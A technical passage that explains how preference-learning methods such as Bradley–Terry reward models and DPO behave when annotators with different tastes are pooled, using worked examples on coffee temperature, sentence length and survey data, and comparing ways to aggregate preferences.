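The derivative of the loss explains this. Take a finite set of outputs, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. If $P(a \succ c)$ is the pooled rate at which $a$ beats $c$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $a$ is, up to a constant factor,

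$$\sum_{c \neq a}\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) - P(a \succ c)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every output, so

$$\sum_{c \neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a}P(a \succ c).$$

Dividing both sides by the number of rivals gives the average win rate of $a$, with the model's prediction on the left and the observed rate on the right. The model can be wrong about every pair and still get every average right. In the example with x, y and z, x's win rates against its two rivals are 0.70 and 0.74 in the data and 0.66 and 0.79 in the model, and both sets average about 0.72.

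Raising an output's score raises its predicted chance of beating each rival. An output with a higher score therefore has a higher average win rate, and the reward model ranks outputs by that rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this as its main theorem. It calls the average win rate the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Its version adds a small penalty on large scores to guarantee the loss has a minimum. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, the observed win rate exceeds the predicted one by an amount proportional to the score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for DPO, which ranks outputs by how much more probable they become relative to the pretrained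 model.

The same reasoning applies to a continuous range of temperatures. Dumoulin and colleagues do not report win rates for the coffees, but one can calculate them from the experiment's setup, in which both temperatures are uniformly random between −10 and 10:

| Temperature | Annotator 1's win rate | Annotator 2's win rate | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (iced) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
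| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 (hot) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The pooled rate peaks once, near 1.5, instead of at each favorite temperature. Between the two favorites, making the coffee one unit warmer lowers annotator 1's win rate by 10 points and raises annotator 2's by about as much. Annotator 2 makes more of the choices, so the pooled rate slowly rises. It starts to fall as the coffee approaches 2.5, because annotator 2 hardly notices the last unit of warmth, while annotator 1 still notices it.

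Dumoulin and colleagues conclude that neither annotator enjoys the result, but by this calculation it is worse for annotator 1. The coffee at 1.5 is 16 standard deviations from annotator 1's ideal, while annotator 2 would still pick it over the one at 2.5 in 38% of comparisons.

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the reward model ranks outputs by their average value to annotators if individual departures from that average are independent and identically distributed across outputs. The coffee drinkers violate the independence assumption, since anyone who loves iced coffee dislikes hot coffee.

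### The ranking depends on the alternatives

Hot coffee at 2.5 beats lukewarm coffee at 0 in 57% of direct comparisons, yet its average win rate is slightly lower than lukewarm coffee's. Lukewarm coffee wins more often against other temperatures because annotator 1 prefers it to three quarters of the range and prefers hot coffee to only half. If the annotators had the same tastes but compared only −2.5, 0 and 2.5, the average win rates would be 0.40, 0.51 and 0.59 respectively, and hot coffee would come first.

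This can't happen with a single annotator who fits the Bradley–Terry model, given enough data, because the true scores fit every pair no matter how often it appears. With pooled annotators, the choice of comparisons affects the ranking even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three outputs:

| | First output | Second output | Third output |
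|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's scores | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's scores | 3 | 9 | 4 |

If the third output makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks the second output above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. When the three outputs are equally common, doubling the noise also reverses the order of the first two. With a single annotator, an unknown noise level affects the proportions but not the ranking.

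Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies of an output to the data can also substantially change the rewards that standard training learns. The Borda theorem relies on all pairs being compared equally often, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that it may fail when they are not.

### Short and long sentences

A minority's mild preference for a compromise can be enough to rank it first. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, with an average win rate of 50.3% against 49.8% for each of the others.

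Dumoulin and colleagues ran a similar test with real language models, trained on news sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. The annotators were the short-sentence and long-sentence models from the length-bias experiment. The researchers drew 32,768 pairs of sentences from the model trained on all lengths and labeled them in two ways. For the "annotator mixture" data, they chose one of the two models at random to judge each pair. For the "density mixture" data, a single annotator judged every pair, and its $p^*$ was an even mixture of the two models' distributions. Both the annotators and the training method used the length-normalized rule, so the only mismatch was in the number of annotators.

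They then tuned the all-lengths model on each dataset. The model tuned on the density mixture wrote both short and long sentences, with two separate peaks in length. The model tuned on the annotator mixture wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either the short-sentence or the long-sentence model did.

That is a low bar, because neither of those models had seen a sentence of 21 to 29 tokens in training. The preference rates that Dumoulin and colleagues report for each annotator also suggest a somewhat different explanation from the coffee case. Averaging them gives the pooled rates in the last column:

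| Comparison | Short-sentence annotator | Long-sentence annotator | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Medium over long | 98% | 16% | 57% |
| Short over long | 100% | 5% | 53% |

Short sentences beat medium ones 60% of the time here, so medium sentences don't rank first. But pooling has turned two strong, opposite tastes into three weak preferences. The tuned model probably kept writing medium-length sentences because the pooled data did little to push it toward another length. The rates also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, though this check is rough because they are averages over many sentences. The first two rates imply that short should beat long about two thirds of the time, but the pooled rate is 53%.

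The experiment shows that when the single-annotator assumption fails, the method can miss a pattern it would otherwise recover. It is weaker evidence about how serious the problem is in practice, because the annotators are simulated, the models are small, and the tastes split evenly between two extremes. Real annotators might disagree less sharply, or in hundreds of small ways that partly cancel out.

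### Evidence from people

Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in survey data from the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and estimated each group's scores for the four answers. The third answer had the highest average win rate, although every group ranked it second or third. Moving 20% of the sampling probability to different alternatives changed the winner. The respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so the result depends on an assumed choice rule.

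Siththaranjan and colleagues used human comparisons of chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators judged about half the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the combined data. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

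| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against jailbreaks. The unrecorded difference between annotators was the instruction they followed, not their taste. The researchers did not use these scores to tune a chatbot.

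## Telling annotators apart and choosing how to combine them

### Fitting two annotators instead of one

If pooling fails because the method assumes one annotator, an obvious repair is to assume two. Dumoulin and colleagues tried this on the pooled coffee comparisons. They made two copies of the pretrained model, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and predicted each choice with the same kind of average that had generated it:

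$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = w_1\frac{\pi_1(x_A)}{\pi_1(x_A)+\pi_1(x_B)} + w_2\frac{\pi_2(x_A)}{\pi_2(x_A)+\pi_2(x_B)}, \qquad w_1+w_2=1.$$

Two identical copies could stay identical during training, so the researchers added a little random noise to each. After training with the usual loss, one copy matched the iced-coffee drinker's distribution and the other matched the hot-coffee drinker's, although the data didn't include who made each choice.

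The repair requires knowing the number of groups in advance. It also failed in the experiment with short and long sentences, and Dumoulin and colleagues do not explain why. They suggest replacing the group label with a continuous variable, so that nobody has to choose the number of groups, but had not tried it.

Developers could also record an ID for each annotator, so that the reward model can learn to predict that person's choices. If they know that preferences are polarized, and that age or location predicts which side a person takes, they can give the model each annotator's age or location instead. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions about how annotators choose could erase underrepresented perspectives.

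### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

Without IDs or background information, the groups can be identified only from the annotators' choices, and sometimes those are not enough. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider annotators who score an output by $b^\top\psi(x)$, where $\psi(x)$ lists features of the output, such as its relevance and style, and $b$ gives the annotator's weight on each. Suppose half the annotators have weights $b$ and the other half have $-b$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever $b$ is, so even unlimited data could not distinguish these two groups from annotators who choose at random.

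Asking people to pick the best of three options can reveal people with opposing preferences. Suppose half of a group of coffee drinkers score iced, lukewarm and hot coffee at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2.

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from all three, two opposite camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Chosen from all three, random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |

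Every pair still splits evenly, but lukewarm coffee is rarely anyone's favorite of the three.

Chidambaram and colleagues generalize this with a theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and others. Let $f$ be the distribution of $b$ in the population, and let people choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{b^\top\psi(x)}$. Then no other distribution gives the same choice probabilities if:

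- people choose from at least three options;
- $b$ is independent of the options they see;
- the options' feature vectors cover an open set that includes zero;
- the moments $m_l = \int \|b\|^l f(b)\,db$ are finite and satisfy $\sum_{l\ge1} m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails.

One choice per person is enough, given infinitely many people. But the theorem assumes that scores are linear in known features and that those features vary freely, which would be hard to verify for text.

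The researchers tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases. The training method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and tuning a separate policy for each group. On the opposite personalities, its accuracy was 52% and 55% with two-way choices and 58% for both with three-way choices, compared with 76% and 77% for policies trained with the true group labels. Three-way choices helped, but most of the gap remained, and some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three options.

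Even when people do lean in different directions, a single comparison doesn't show whether the difference will last. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define three quantities for each pair of outputs. The overall lean $\mu$ runs from −1 to 1. Lasting disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of the individual annotators' leans. The third, $\alpha$, is how often an annotator has no strict preference and picks at random because the form demands an answer. Anonymous choices determine $\mu$, but any values that satisfy

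$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

fit them equally well. A 50–50 split could come from annotators who all choose noisily ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), two camps that never waver ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$), or annotators who all see a tie ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$).

Asking the same person twice separates the camps from the other two cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

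where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two annotators disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator gives two different answers. Two unwavering camps disagree with each other half the time in random pairings, but no one contradicts themselves, so $\tau = 1$. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals $\alpha$.

The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers to the same comparison are independent apart from their tastes. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. The guarantees also require many repeated labels. If $\tau$ lies 0.1 from the cutoff for treating disagreement as lasting, the bound requires about 15,000 repeats of a single comparison to classify it with 95% confidence. In simulations with wider margins, 64 or fewer repeats were enough, alongside 512 ordinary labels.

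### Why the coffee repair could still work

Saravanan and colleagues analyze each pair of outputs separately. The coffee repair links the pairs by assuming exactly two annotators who each follow the Luce rule. Under this rule, an annotator's odds of choosing A over C equal their odds of choosing A over B multiplied by their odds of choosing B over C. The pooled rates deviate from this pattern, and the way they deviate provides information about the two annotators.

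With $n$ outputs, each of the two annotators has $n-1$ free weights, and the share of choices made by the first annotator is one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. The data provide $n(n-1)/2$ pooled rates. Four outputs are too few because they give only 6 rates for 7 unknowns. Five could be enough, since they give 10 rates for 9 unknowns.

The published results agree with this count. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry annotators is generically identifiable if there are at least five outputs and the data cover every pair. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines "generically" to mean that any exceptions have measure zero, so randomly drawn weights would almost never be among them. Two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes are an exception, but the coffee drinkers are not, because one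 has much narrower tastes than the other and they make different shares of the choices.

Allowing a continuous range of tastes removes this advantage. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's scores follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which liking one output can be correlated with liking or disliking another. They prove that with three or more outputs, infinitely many such distributions give the same pairwise rates. For example, if all the average scores are equal, every pair splits 50–50 regardless of the correlations. Best-of-three choices determine the distribution, up to shifts and rescaling that never affect a choice.

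Even when groups of annotators are identifiable, telling them apart can take a lot of data. Suppose half the annotators choose x over y and y over z 60% of the time, and the other half are indifferent. Overall, they choose x over z 59.6% of the time, while a single Bradley–Terry annotator who matched their pooled rates on the other two pairs would do so 59.9% of the time. It would take roughly 30,000 comparisons of x and z just to bring the standard error down to the size of that gap. The annotators' tastes in the sentence experiment were much stronger, so the failure there probably had another cause, perhaps the difficulty of training two language models at once.

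### The case for average reward

Developers who can separate the groups may still need one policy for everyone. They may not know which group a user belongs to, or they may want all users to get the same answers about facts and safety.

Shirali and colleagues argue that this policy should maximize the average reward across types of people. Comparisons determine each type's scores only up to a constant, so that constant should not affect how the combined scores rank responses. Suppose type A scores two responses 1 and 4, and type B scores them 2 and 0. If we rank responses by their lowest score, the first response wins, 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of type B's scores changes none of B's choices, but now the second response wins, 4 to 1. The average favors the second response in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, if a response's combined score depends only on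 the types' scores for that response, it must be a weighted sum of those scores, plus a constant, to avoid this problem. Weighting each person equally then gives the average.

Standard training ranks outputs by average win rate instead, which can produce a different ranking. In the earlier example where medium-length summaries narrowly came first, short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. In the survey question about electric vehicles, the compromise had the highest win rate, but "not at all likely", the Republicans' top answer, has a higher average reward.

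Average reward, unlike win rate, also doesn't depend on which alternatives the annotators saw. Shirali and colleagues checked 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the win-rate ranking in 306 of them, and the top answer in 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

Anonymous comparisons, however, don't determine average reward. Suppose people choose x over y 60% of the time in the pooled data. If everyone has the same taste, x leads by 0.41 points on average. If instead two thirds of people choose x 90% of the time and the rest choose it once in a thousand, the pooled rate is still 60%, but y leads by 0.84 points. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average-reward ranking in general without information about the annotators. They allow that further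 assumptions might make it possible, and assuming exactly two Luce annotators is one such assumption.

If the data include even two comparisons by the same person, developers can estimate how much people's score differences vary and use this to correct DPO's loss approximately. Like Saravanan and colleagues' repeated labels, these comparisons measure how consistently individuals depart from the pooled rate.

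An exact method needs much more. Suppose one person of each type labels every pair, and $d_u$ is type $u$'s score for $x_A$ minus its score for $x_B$. Among the pairs on which all types agree, the odds in favor of $x_A$ are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(d_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}.$$

The log-odds are therefore the average difference times the number of types, so a rescaled DPO loss on the unanimous pairs yields the right policy. But this method discards every pair on which the types disagree. If each type is equally likely to choose either output, three types agree on a quarter of the pairs and ten types on one in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that depends on the outputs only through the policy and the pretrained model must discard the pairs with disagreement to yield the right policy.

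They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot comparisons that they had relabeled using three simulated types of annotator, each with a different taste in response length. With DPO, agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test didn't measure the harm from discarding data. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the data. This uses all the comparisons, but developers must know the types and train a model for each.

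### Other aims for a shared policy

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue for win rate in *Preference learning made easy*. They require an evaluation to meet two conditions. When the policy and its rival each have only one possible output, the evaluation should rise with the probability that the policy's output wins. It should also weight prompts and outputs by how often they occur. They prove that only the average of $h(P(\text{win}))$ meets both conditions, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Ordinary win rate is the case where $h$ is the identity. Average reward also fits this form, but only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices, and pooled data can violate that model.

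Anonymous comparisons are enough to estimate win rate, but win rate takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so including this information has a low win rate. Including it would give a higher average reward, though, because it matters so much to the low-income minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

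Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much reward a group loses compared with its own best policy. Regret is a difference between rewards, so adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't affect it. In a test based on opinion surveys from four countries, their method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under standard DPO to 1.73.

A policy can also sample from a mixture of the groups' distributions, as in Dumoulin and colleagues' density mixture, and so keep each group's peak. Applied to the two coffee drinkers, with $\log p_i^*$ as each one's score and no KL penalty, the four aims give very different results:

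| Aim | Coffee served |
|---|---|
| Highest average reward | −2.1 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | −1.5 |
| Highest average win rate | about 1.3 |
| Mixture of both distributions | near −2.5 two fifths of the time, near 2.5 the rest |

Maximizing average reward selects a temperature close to the iced-coffee drinker's favorite, although the other person makes most of the choices. The iced-coffee drinker has a much narrower distribution, so their score falls faster as the temperature moves away from their favorite. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger score differences, so averaging gives them more influence. Their consistency may reflect strong feelings or just careful labeling.

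The mixture is the only one of the four that regularly serves hot coffee, but it still gives each person the other's favorite much of the time. Its average win rate is about 0.72, compared with 0.78 for always serving coffee at 1.3. Variety by itself can't raise the win rate against a fixed set of rivals, because a policy's win rate is the average of its outputs' win rates. Variety makes sense for coffee or poetry, but a medical chatbot shouldn't alternate between two groups' beliefs about a drug. Shirali and colleagues argue for average reward, but they call the choice a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

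### Disagreement among real annotators

Real annotators disagree for reasons that none of these simulations include. According to Saravanan and colleagues, Michael Zhang and others (2025) found that disagreement in preference datasets often comes from unclear tasks, differences in response style, or refusals to answer, rather than from labeling errors. When a task is unclear, the remedy is to write better instructions rather than train a separate policy for each interpretation.

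Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning aims to detect such hidden differences. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each output a distribution of scores. In one version this is a bell curve with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, and the model predicts

$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x_A)-m(x_B)}{\sqrt{s(x_A)^2+s(x_B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s(x)$ means that annotators' choices about an output are hard to reconcile. The researchers also compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs. The rest comes from hidden context, such as who was judging or what instructions they had.

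They applied this to the chatbot comparisons in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The value of $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A second version, which spreads the scores over fixed values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So the method detected the mixture without knowing which instructions each annotator had followed. But since $r^2$ varies so much between versions, a single value is hard to interpret. The model also treats the two outputs' scores as independent, so it can flag disputed outputs but can't show which opinions go together.

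The distributions were useful for safety. When the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a very low score, the second version gave the higher score to the harmful answer to a jailbreak 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement as error. It assumes that each pair has one correct label, which annotator $k$ reports with probability $\eta_k$. Training alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and updating the policy and the reliabilities $\eta_k$. On MultiPref, a dataset with IDs for 227 human annotators, the method rated most annotators as highly reliable and gave less weight to the rest. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge,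 rose from 39.3% with standard DPO to 44.4% for Llama-3-8B, and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Mistral-7B.

These gains suggest that some labels were poor, but the benchmark does not measure how well the policy serves each of the 227 people. This method would treat someone with unusual but consistent tastes as unreliable. If the estimated probability that a label is correct falls below one half, training pushes the policy toward the output that the annotator rejected. Developers could instead use the same annotator IDs to learn a minority's preferences.
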